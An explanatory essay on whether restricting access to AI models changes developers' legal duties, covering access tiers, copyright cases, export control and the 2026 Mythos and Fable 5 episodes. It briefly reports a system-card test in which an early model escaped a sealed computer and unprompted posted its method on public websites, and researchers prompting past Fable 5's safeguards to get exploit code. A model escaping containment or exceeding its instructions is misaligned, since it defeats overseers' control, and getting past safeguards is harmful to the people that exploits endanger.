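# Whether restricting who can access an AI model changes what its developer owes

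## Access tiers and the kinds of duty a developer can owe

A company that trains an AI model must decide who may use it. It can keep the model for its own staff, share it with outside researchers, open it to customers it has vetted, offer it to the public through an app, or publish the model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which make up the working model when combined with the software that runs them). Each of these options is an access tier. Developers also have legal duties under copyright, export control, biosecurity and product liability law and, more recently, under statutes written for the most powerful models. Much of that law is older than the idea of an access tier, so it is often unclear whether a developer that chooses a narrow tier owes less than one that sells to everyone.

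The question became practical on 7 April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It did not plan to make the model generally available.

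A week later its competitor OpenAI also restricted a model, though less tightly. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a version of GPT‑5.4 that refuses fewer security requests. OpenAI was opening its vetting programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, but it reserved the new model for the programme's highest tiers.

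Anthropic restricted access to the model but still planned to sell it. Once their free credits ran out, Glasswing participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $125 per million of output. By June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the leading labs as converging on selective access. Leicht's essay *Cut Off* (May 2026) gives reasons to expect selective access to last: fear of misuse, rivals who copy a model by training on its outputs, scarce computing power, and a US government that wants a say in who gets access.

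### The tiers

| Access tier | Who can use the model | Who holds the weights | Can the developer monitor use? | Can it withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer only, including for research and for building other models | The developer | Yes | Yes |
| Research-only release | Outside researchers, under terms that bar uses other than study or evaluation | The developer, or researchers who received a copy | Yes through an interface, hardly at all over a copy | Yes through an interface; for a copy, only by contract |
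| Restricted release | Customers or partners whom the developer has vetted | Usually the developer or its cloud provider | Usually | Yes, if hosted |
| Staged release | A group that grows step by step, with a review between steps | Depends on the step | Depends on the step | Until the developer publishes the weights |
| Public hosted release | Anyone, through an app or programming interface | The developer or its cloud provider | Usually | Yes |
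| Open-weight release | Anyone who downloads the weights | Everyone who downloads them | No | No |

These tiers resemble the scale from fully closed to fully open that Solaiman (2023) drew up from five years of releases in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Solaiman separates gating, the choice of whom to admit, from the choice between hosting a model and letting people download it. This distinction is useful legally because a developer can bind the people it admits with a contract, but can cut them off only if the weights stay on servers it controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits Shevlane with the term "structured access" for combining gating and hosting through a controlled interface, which lets the developer enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke permission.

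Gating a download is a much weaker restriction than hosting the model, because recipients can pass the files on. Someone did this in 2023 with the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had shared with approved researchers. Weights can also leak when a model is hosted. Solaiman records that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered hosted access.

Monitoring also depends on what records the developer keeps and whose platform the customer uses, which the name of a tier does not reveal. OpenAI warned that customers of its permissive models might face limits on "zero data retention", under which the developer keeps no record of what a customer does. It also warned that it sees less when customers reach a model through another company's platform. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the vetting scheme that admitted the Glasswing partners in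 October 2026, requires data retention but lets organisations with an exemption do without it for internal work. A vetted customer with this exemption may leave fewer records than an ordinary subscriber.

Withdrawing access is simpler. Anthropic reserves the right to limit or end access to the programme at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A host can also cut off all users at once. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it disabled its two newest models after a US government order barred foreign nationals from using them.

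A model restricted to internal use can still affect outsiders, even though the developer has the most control at this tier. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before its announcement, after a 24-hour review meant to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. In the model's system card, a document on its abilities and risks, Anthropic describes a test in which a simulated user told an early version to break out of a sealed computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked.

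### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI ran the best-known early staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model. It published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) write that OpenAI delayed the larger versions because it worried that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. Between releases, OpenAI used the smaller versions to study risks, and it hoped that others would use the time to prepare.

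OpenAI also let four institutions, including Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, study the unpublished versions of GPT-2, either under a non-commercial agreement that gave them the model or through a secure interface. Their findings informed its final decision. People surveyed by the Cornell team gave text from the largest version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, and OpenAI took the small gap as a reason to go ahead. The Middlebury team's finding that extremists could train GPT-2 further to produce propaganda was a reason against release. OpenAI published the full model after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

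It is hard to say how much the staged release contributed to the absence of misuse. By August, OpenAI had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and one group went on to publish a similar model. GPT-2 may also have been too weak to be worth misusing.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size, and it could not reverse any stage because each one made the weights public. In 2026 Anthropic staged access by audience instead, which it could reverse. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more partners would get access, in addition to the roughly 50 that already had it, once they met security requirements. A week later the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the public. Less than three months earlier, it had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient, according to Axios'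 *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OpenAI likewise gave selected partners access to its GPT‑5.6 models before a broader release, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

### Narrow access with fewer safeguards

A model available to fewer people can have fewer safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help or taking dangerous actions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, confirms that both run on the same weights. Their safeguards differ. Fable 5 has classifiers, programs that scan conversations for risky topics, and when they detect cybersecurity work, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards for the trusted partners who use Mythos 5. The company judged that the model without safeguards could give significant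 help to well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons.

Mythos Preview had followed the same pattern. Classifiers monitored the partners' use, but Anthropic chose not to block flagged exchanges, so that defenders could work without interruption. It planned to block prohibited uses in models for general release. OpenAI's access levels are similar. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) lists standard safeguards for ordinary users of GPT‑5.5, more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and the "most permissive behavior" for the few with access to GPT‑5.5‑Cyber. OpenAI trained GPT‑5.5‑Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be significantly more capable than the public model.

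The developers offer weaker safeguards on the model in exchange for stricter conditions on the customer. Under Anthropic's October rules, an organisation that wants "Red Team Access", for authorised attacks on computer systems, must attest to background checks and control of its staff's devices, and may enrol up to 75 people. "Specialized Access", for testing systems such as power grids, has a limit of 25 people, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how well customers guard their accounts and supervise their employees. Developers have no way to test this that is comparable to attacking a filter thousands of times.

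### Five duties and four groups of people

A developer can owe five kinds of duty:

- **Preventing harm:** testing the model, adding safeguards and holding back a release that is too dangerous.
- **Securing the weights:** keeping thieves and careless insiders from letting the files out. After an open-weight release there is nothing left to secure.
- **Disclosing to the public:** publishing what the developer knows about the model's abilities and risks.
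- **Reporting to an authority:** telling a regulator about incidents or test results, possibly in confidence.
- **Compensating the injured:** paying for harm that has already happened.

Only some of what developers do under these headings is a legal duty. For the first time, Anthropic published a system card for a model it was not releasing generally, Mythos Preview, and it noted that its own safety policy had not required it to withhold the model. In *After Mythos*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called the restraint responsible but voluntary, and warned that little in current governance would reliably compel the next developer to do the same. Voluntary practice can still acquire legal weight, because courts often look at what comparable companies do when judging whether someone was careful enough.

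A developer's duty also depends on whom it is owed to. Suppose a vetted security firm runs a restricted model, and the model accidentally shuts down a hospital's network. The firm is a *user*, and its contract with the developer may limit what it can claim. The hospital is a *bystander* and never agreed to any such limit. Authors whose books the developer copied for training are *rights holders*, and their complaint about the copying does not depend on who later used the model. The developer may also owe the *state* a licence application, a safety assessment or an incident report, and the state can impose a fine even if nobody was harmed.

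Restricting access shrinks the first of these groups far more than the others. A model with a few hundred users could still affect a very large number of bystanders. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack on the partner's code could affect more than 100 million people.

### Triggers and standards of care

The trigger for a legal duty is easy to confuse with the standard of care. The trigger is the event that starts the duty, such as copying a book, possessing a dangerous material, transferring technology abroad, supplying a product or causing harm. The standard of care determines how much the duty requires. A company that served only 50 partners could fail to show that no duty arose but still show that it took enough care for a release of that size.

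Restricting access can affect whether a duty arises only if the event that triggers the duty involves access. Duties triggered by copying are unaffected, because copying happens during training, before anyone has chosen an access tier. Restrictions can matter when the trigger is supply. The law firm CMS, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, found it unclear whether the EU's AI Act reached Mythos Preview. The Act covers models that a company has placed on the market, meaning first made available in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. It also covers some cases in which people in the Union use a system's output, and it exempts certain research and testing before market placement.

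For the standard of care, a common starting point in American negligence law is a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

$$B < P \times L$$

OpenAI's case for tiered access fits this formula well. The company argued in April that "risk isn't defined by the model alone" but also by the user and the level of access, which amounts to a claim about *P*. But restricting access does not always lower *P* by much. Suppose a public model has a million users, one in 10,000 of them attempts something harmful, and safeguards stop 99% of attempts, so that one attempt succeeds. If the same model, without safeguards, is given to 1,000 vetted users with the same share of bad actors, the expected number of successes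 is 0.1. Cutting the number of users a thousandfold has reduced the risk only tenfold. At 10,000 users, the restricted model is as risky as the public one, unless the vetting itself keeps bad actors out. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will eventually need the most advanced cyber capabilities, and at that scale limiting the risk would depend almost entirely on the vetting.

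Restricting access doesn't change *L* if a single successful attack does as much damage whoever launches it. It can lower *B*, because a company can examine 50 customers one by one but not millions. A court might therefore expect a developer to scrutinize each customer more closely in a restricted release than in a public one.

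## Copyright: copying during training and supply to the public

Copyright consists of several separate rights, and a developer can infringe some of them before releasing anything. In the United States, only the copyright owner may reproduce a work, adapt it, distribute copies to the public, or perform or display it publicly. European law has a similar reproduction right and a right of "communication to the public", which covers putting a work online.

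A developer reproduces books, articles and images when it downloads them, and again when it cleans, stores and trains on them. Copying can infringe even if no outsider sees the copies, so a developer that keeps its model secret needs a licence or a legal exception just as much as one that sells it, although secrecy makes the copying harder to discover. A developer could also infringe the adaptation right in private, but a court would first have to find an author's protected expression in the model's weights, which do not resemble the original work.

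The rights of distribution, performance and display usually apply only once a model is released. Users of a hosted model don't receive its weights, so any infringement at that stage lies in the outputs, such as song lyrics reproduced by a chatbot. Publishing the weights could count as distribution, but only if they contain copies of the training works, and European courts disagree about whether they do.

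How many people make up "the public" is also uncertain. The EU's Court of Justice looks for an indeterminate and fairly large number of potential recipients, and in 2012 it held that a dentist who played music to patients was not communicating it to the public. Fifty partner companies could be a large enough audience to count if each gives access to thousands of employees.

### Fair use

The main American defence is fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission. According to the law firm Reed Smith, courts weigh the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. No single factor is decisive.

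Under the first fair use factor, courts ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. A research-only release looks less commercial than a sale, but research inside a company can still be commercial. In one such case, decided in 1994, a scientist at the oil company Texaco had photocopied eight journal articles to keep in the scientist's own files. A federal appeals court in New York held that this was not fair use, partly because publishers already offered a licence for photocopying.

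The second factor is the same at every tier, because a novel is equally creative whoever uses the model. Access can matter to the third factor, because courts sometimes consider how much of a work reaches the public as well as how much the defendant copied. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the same New York court let Google scan entire books for a search engine that showed users only snippets. A hosted model with output filters resembles that search engine more closely than downloadable weights do.

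Public and commercial release doesn't rule out fair use. UpCodes, a for-profit company, posted technical standards online in full after governments had made them part of the law. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UPCODES Inc*, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia found that the company's fair use defence would probably succeed.

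### Bartz, Kadrey and Ross

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training the Claude models on books was fair use. He assumed for the sake of argument that the models retained compressed copies of the books. This did not change the result, because Anthropic had put filters between the models and their users, and the authors did not allege that any infringing text had reached the public. The reasoning helps a developer that publishes weights less than one that keeps its model on its own servers, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters.

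Anthropic had also downloaded over seven million books from pirate sites and kept them in a general-purpose library, including some it decided not to use for training. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) stresses that the judge found the training lawful but the building of the pirate library unlawful. Anthropic's liability for those copies did not depend on anyone outside the company reading them.

Anthropic settled the library claims for $1.5 billion, and a second judge approved the settlement in July 2026, rejecting arguments that it was too small. It is the largest known settlement of a US copyright case, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Anthropic will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. Authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic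 settlement over pirated books* (2026).

If the case had gone to trial, the law would generally have allowed damages of $750 to $150,000 per book, with the top of the range reserved for wilful infringement. For 482,000 books, the total would be between about $360 million and $72 billion. These amounts depend on how many works the developer copied, not on how many people used Claude.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, which thirteen authors had brought over the Llama models. PayAuthors, a site that tracks these lawsuits, reports in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) that Chhabria found the use highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm, but they had produced no evidence of it. Chhabria warned that other authors might win by showing "market dilution", in which a model produces so many competing works that the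 originals sell less. Llama's weights were available to download, so an open-weight release did not by itself defeat Meta's fair use defence. But the models had memorised little, and testing could not extract more than 50 words from any of the authors' books.

The surviving claim in *Kadrey* shows that a developer can distribute works before it releases a model. Meta obtained pirated books through BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also upload parts of it to others. Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* reports that Meta now argues any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use. The plaintiffs have asked Chhabria for permission to appeal the training ruling, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

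The first appellate ruling on AI training came in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in a judgment. Ross Intelligence, a startup, commissioned about 25,000 memos that paired legal questions with passages from judgments, and the memo writers took many of the questions from headnotes. Ross then trained a search engine on the memos. The engine showed users passages from judgments, never headnotes. On appeal, Ross therefore framed the issue as whether fair use protected its "internal use" of the headnotes when its outputs did not infringe (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* case page).

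On 29 September 2026, the appeals court in Philadelphia affirmed that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes, although its customers never saw them. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that Ross had aspired to be a direct competitor and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. Ross had advertised its product against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

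The decision may not apply to chatbots. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, noted before the hearing that Ross's AI was not generative, that the headnotes were relatively uncreative, and that Ross competed more directly with the copyright owner than the large AI companies do. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*, the court refused a rehearing on 2 December, but Ross plans to take the case to the Supreme Court.

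### Which market harms depend on access

How much restricting access to a model affects a fair use defence depends largely on which market harms the court counts. If the model's outputs reproduce a book or flood the market with substitutes, the harm grows with the number of people who receive them, and restricting access reduces it. But rights holders also say they lose the licence fee the developer should have paid, and that loss occurs at training, even if nobody ever uses the model.

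Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for training licences as market harm, but the trial judge in *Ross* counted harm to a potential market for AI training data. The issue is now before a federal court in New York in the combined copyright cases against OpenAI. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues there that robust licensing markets for training already exist and that harm to them counts. If so, an unreleased model could harm authors' licensing income as much as a public one. The law professor Matthew Sag (2026) replies in an amicus brief that copyright owners cannot control markets for transformative uses and that licensing at internet scale is impossible. He would have courts judge a use by the model's outputs under realistic conditions, which would give a developer with few users and good filters a strong defence.

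### Europe's exceptions for text and data mining

The EU has no general fair use defence, but its Directive 2019/790 contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the use of software to find patterns in large collections of works. Article 3 allows research organisations and cultural heritage institutions to copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and rights holders cannot opt out. Article 4 allows anyone, including a company, to copy lawfully accessible works for mining unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that right. For works online, that means a machine-readable reservation.

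Whether the exceptions in Articles 3 and 4 apply depends on who is copying and why, not on how widely the model will circulate. A company that trains a model only for internal use falls under Article 4 and must respect opt-outs. A university may rely on Article 3 even if it publishes its results. Neither exception permits communicating the copied works to the public.

The main test of Article 3 concerned LAION, a German non-profit that compiled a free dataset of links to almost six billion images with descriptions. A photographer sued because LAION had downloaded one of his pictures to check that it matched its description. In 2024 a court in Hamburg ruled for LAION under the German version of Article 3. It held that LAION had made the copy for research, and that later commercial use of the dataset did not change that purpose. The Hamburg appeals court upheld the result in December 2025.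 It added that Article 4 would also have protected LAION, because the photographer had not shown that the opt-out on the photo agency's website was machine-readable in 2021.

### Whether weights contain copies

The LAION case was about a dataset, so the court did not need to decide whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. Courts in Munich and London addressed that question within a week of each other in November 2025.

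| Case | What the claimant objected to | Do the weights contain copies? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographer v. LAION, Hamburg | Downloading a photograph to build a dataset | Not at issue | LAION won |
| GEMA v. OpenAI, Munich | Lyrics of nine German songs in OpenAI's models and their outputs | Yes, for lyrics the models had memorised | GEMA largely won |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI, London | Supplying in Britain an image generator trained abroad | No | Stability AI won on this point |

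GEMA, a society that collects royalties for musicians, showed that simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics almost word for word. The Munich court concluded that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights. It held that the mining exception did not apply, because that exception allows copying to analyse a work, and a model that can reproduce the lyrics has stored the work itself. The court also held OpenAI, rather than the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the outputs.

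Getty had to drop its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. The judge accepted that a digital object could be an infringing copy, but found that the model's weights had never stored any of Getty's photographs. She later gave Getty permission to appeal.

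The two decisions may conflict less than they seem to, because a model can memorise a famous song and retain nothing recognisable of one photograph among billions. If the outcome depends on the work, a developer can learn its exposure by testing how much its model reproduces. The access tier then determines how serious the problem is. On the Munich court's reasoning, a developer that stores a model on a German server may already be reproducing the lyrics, and if it publishes the weights, it also makes the lyrics available to everyone. On the London court's reasoning, neither act infringes copyright in the photographs.

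### Research as a way to launder data

Critics object that a commercial developer can get around copyright by letting researchers do the copying. The technologist Andy Baio called this "AI data laundering" in 2022, pointing out that Stability AI had helped fund LAION and academic research behind its image generator.

Whether laundering works depends on what the researchers hand over. They may keep copies made under Article 3 only for scientific research, so they cannot give a company a collection of books for building a product. If they publish links, as LAION did, the company must download the works itself and respect any opt-outs under Article 4. But if they hand over model weights that contain no copies, the company benefits from works whose owners had opted out without copying anything itself. The objection is therefore sound for models that have memorised little, and weaker for those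 that can reproduce their training data.

The directive's one safeguard excludes an organisation from Article 3 if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to its results. The photographer raised LAION's links to commercial firms, but the Hamburg court saw no proof of such an arrangement, and LAION had given its dataset to everyone free of charge. A laboratory that shared its model only with its controlling company would be in a worse position than one that published the model openly.

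American courts examine each use separately, so a research purpose at the start would not automatically cover a later sale. Judge Alsup found the training lawful but did not let that excuse the library of pirated books. Meta first shared LLaMA only with approved researchers and later licensed its successors for commercial use. Judge Chhabria treated Meta's training as commercial, even though the models were free to download, because Meta expected to make money from them.

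### Limited publication

American copyright law has an old rule for selective sharing. For most of the twentieth century, an author who published a work without a copyright notice could lose the rights in it, so courts had to decide whether showing a manuscript to a few people counted as publication. Authors kept their rights if they had made only a "limited publication", which meant sharing the work with a selected group, for a limited purpose, and without the right to pass it on. In *White v. Kimmel* (1952), a manuscript failed this test because its recipients were free to circulate it. In 1991, a court held that giving the Oscar statuette to Academy Award winners was only a limited publication.

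A research-only release under a contract that bars sharing would appear to meet all three conditions. But the doctrine protects people who share their own work, and it doesn't excuse a developer that has copied someone else's. Today it bears on the distribution right, because the statute defines publication largely as distributing copies to the public. A developer that lends weights to a few researchers could argue that it has not distributed them publicly. If the weights contain copies of books, however, the developer has still made a new copy for each researcher, and the reproduction right covers copies that never reach the public.

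### California's training data law

Rights holders cannot sue over copying that they don't know about. California's AB 2013 gives them some information, but only about models that reach the public. Since 1 January 2026, a developer must post a summary of its training data before it makes a generative AI system, or a substantial update, publicly available to Californians. As Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, explains, the summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The law covers free systems and releases going back to 2022, and it has no general exemption for open weights. (The EU's AI Act also requires a copyright policy and a public training summary for general-purpose models on the EU market.)

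AB 2013 clearly does not cover a model that only its developer uses, but it is less clear whether it covers a restricted release. The statute applies to systems meant for "members of the public", a phrase it defines to exclude the developer's affiliates and a hospital's medical staff. Those exclusions would be unnecessary if every selected group already fell outside the phrase, so vetted business customers may count as members of the public. The statute also exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, but a general-purpose model such as Mythos Preview is unlikely to qualify, even if every customer used it for defence.

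The AI company xAI sued in late 2025 to block AB 2013, California's AI training data transparency law. It argues that the law compels it to speak and takes its trade secrets, and its complaint calls the law "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Simpson reports in *xAI v. Bonta*. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, doubts the trade secrets claim, because OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted general summaries without apparent difficulty. If California accepts summaries that vague, xAI will struggle to show that the law forces it to reveal anything valuable. Authors would also learn little from them, since the law doesn't expressly require a list of individual works.

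In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. One of its judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and the duty to disclose remains in force.

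### The rules at each tier

Using a model only internally removes most claims about its outputs and keeps the developer outside AB 2013, but it leaves every claim about the training copies. The developer's exposure depends mainly on where it got its data and what it kept. Authors may never find out that their work was copied, which helps the developer in practice but doesn't change what it owes them.

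Releasing a model only for research strengthens the developer's argument about the purpose of its copying, especially if the developer is a university. German law also lets non-commercial researchers share the works they have copied with a defined circle of people for joint research, and with individual outsiders who check the quality of that research. A company does not gain that privilege by inviting academics to study its commercial model.

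A restricted release usually has as commercial a purpose as a public one, because the customers pay for access. The smaller audience helps the developer only against claims that depend on outputs, and the developer's contracts with its customers do not bind the authors whose work was copied. Developers that relax cybersecurity safeguards for vetted customers have good reason to keep the filters against copied text.

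In a staged release, the developer's fair use argument can weaken at each stage as more outputs reach more people, so a finding that an early stage was fair would not settle the later ones. AB 2013 requires a summary of the training data before the first public stage. A summary for Fable 5 would also describe much of the training data for the restricted Mythos 5, because the two models share the same weights.

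A public hosted release exposes the developer to all the claims about outputs, but the developer can add a filter when a rights holder complains, which it cannot do after an open-weight release. *Kadrey* shows that an open-weight release can still be fair use when the model has memorised little. If a court found copies in the weights, it could order the developer to destroy its own files, but the order would not apply to people who had already downloaded the weights.

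## Export control: when sharing a model needs a licence

Export control depends on who receives a technology and where they are, so the choice of access tier matters more here than in copyright. In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations cover civilian technology that also has military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An exporter owes its duty to the government and must get a licence before making certain exports.

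### Items, exports and releases

The regulations apply to "items", which can be physical goods, software or technology. Technology here means information, such as a chip design, that someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. A model's weights might count as technology, or as software because a computer runs them.

Sending an item out of the United States is an export, whether it goes in a crate or by email. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the regulations also treat this as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. Foreign persons include people on work and student visas, but not US permanent residents or people with refugee status. A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or source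 code, or learns it from a conversation or document.

Most exports don't need a licence. Whether one does depends on the item, its destination, the recipient and what the recipient will do with it. BIS gives sensitive items a code on its Commerce Control List, and the code determines which destinations require a licence. Unlisted items can go to most countries without a licence, but not to embargoed countries, to blacklisted recipients or for uses such as making nuclear weapons.

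BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and without public comment. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), BIS has sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about exports to China.

### Published material and fundamental research

Two exclusions take information outside the regulations. One, § 734.7, covers published technology and software, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on further circulation. Offering a file as a free download on a public website counts as publishing it, but sending it to 50 selected laboratories under a contract that forbids them to share it does not.

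A developer might therefore need a licence to send controlled weights to one researcher in Brazil, but not after posting them for everyone, because controlling individual transfers achieves little once anyone can download the file. Yet the rule places the heavier duty on the more cautious developer. Copyright's limited publication doctrine, by contrast, favoured authors who shared their work selectively.

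The second exclusion, § 734.8, covers technology and software that arise from fundamental research, if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. A university that trains a model and plans to publish the weights can let foreign students work on it beforehand. It loses the exclusion if a sponsor can forbid publication. The exclusion also doesn't cover controlled technology that someone else supplies for the research, so a company that lends its secret weights to a university cannot rely on the university's academic purpose. (European law has similar exclusions, but the Dutch government still required an export licence for a paper on bird flu.)

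A dispute over encryption partly shaped the current American exclusions. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and officials told him that he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. The government moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's rules the following year, but it kept a hard-to-defend distinction that let people export source code printed in a book while requiring a licence to post the same code online.

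In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, and that the licensing scheme gave officials too much discretion to stop them from speaking. The court then withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Before that panel heard it, the government relaxed the rules to let people publish encryption source code if they notified officials.

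*Bernstein* is therefore more a political precedent than a legal one. It also applies imperfectly to model weights. The panel stressed that it was not holding that all software is expressive, and people don't read billions of weights to learn what their author thinks. A developer claiming a constitutional right to publish weights would have a harder case than Bernstein did, though a researcher could reply that other researchers study weights directly.

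### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first tried to control model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) added a code to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of advanced models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have needed a licence to export such weights anywhere in the world, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. The rule made an exception for companies headquartered in certain allied countries if they stored the weights in a sufficiently secure facility. It also covered models trained abroad on controlled American chips.

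The new code applied only to closed weights, following the logic of § 734.7. A developer could therefore avoid the licence requirement, however powerful its model, by publishing the weights, the only access tier it could never reverse.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but BIS announced days earlier that it would not enforce the rule. The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally removed code 4E091 on 19 November 2026. The government therefore still had a code for closed weights in the regulations when it decided to restrict two closed models in June 2026, but it used a different power.

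### The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026 the White House issued Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for reviewing powerful models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order expressly created no licensing requirement. It gave agencies until August to develop a way to assess models' cyber capabilities.

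Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners a week later, on 9 June. The US government and other outside groups had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the release. But researchers at Amazon then got around the safeguards with prompts that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. It later tested eight other models, including several of its own older and weaker ones, and found that all could produce the same exploit demonstration.

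Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. In it, he demanded a licence before any export of either model "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer.

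Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its own foreign employees also lost access. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute. It warned that applying the same standard to all developers would stop nearly every new release, since no company could make a model impossible to misuse.

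On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for sharing Mythos 5 with organisations named in an annex to a second letter, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government knew who would be using it.

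On the same day, OpenAI released GPT‑5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Officials had asked it to delay the wider release while they examined security concerns. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling the limited release a "short-term step" towards broader availability. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had received a request rather than an order, but it had good reason to agree, having just seen Anthropic lose its newest models.

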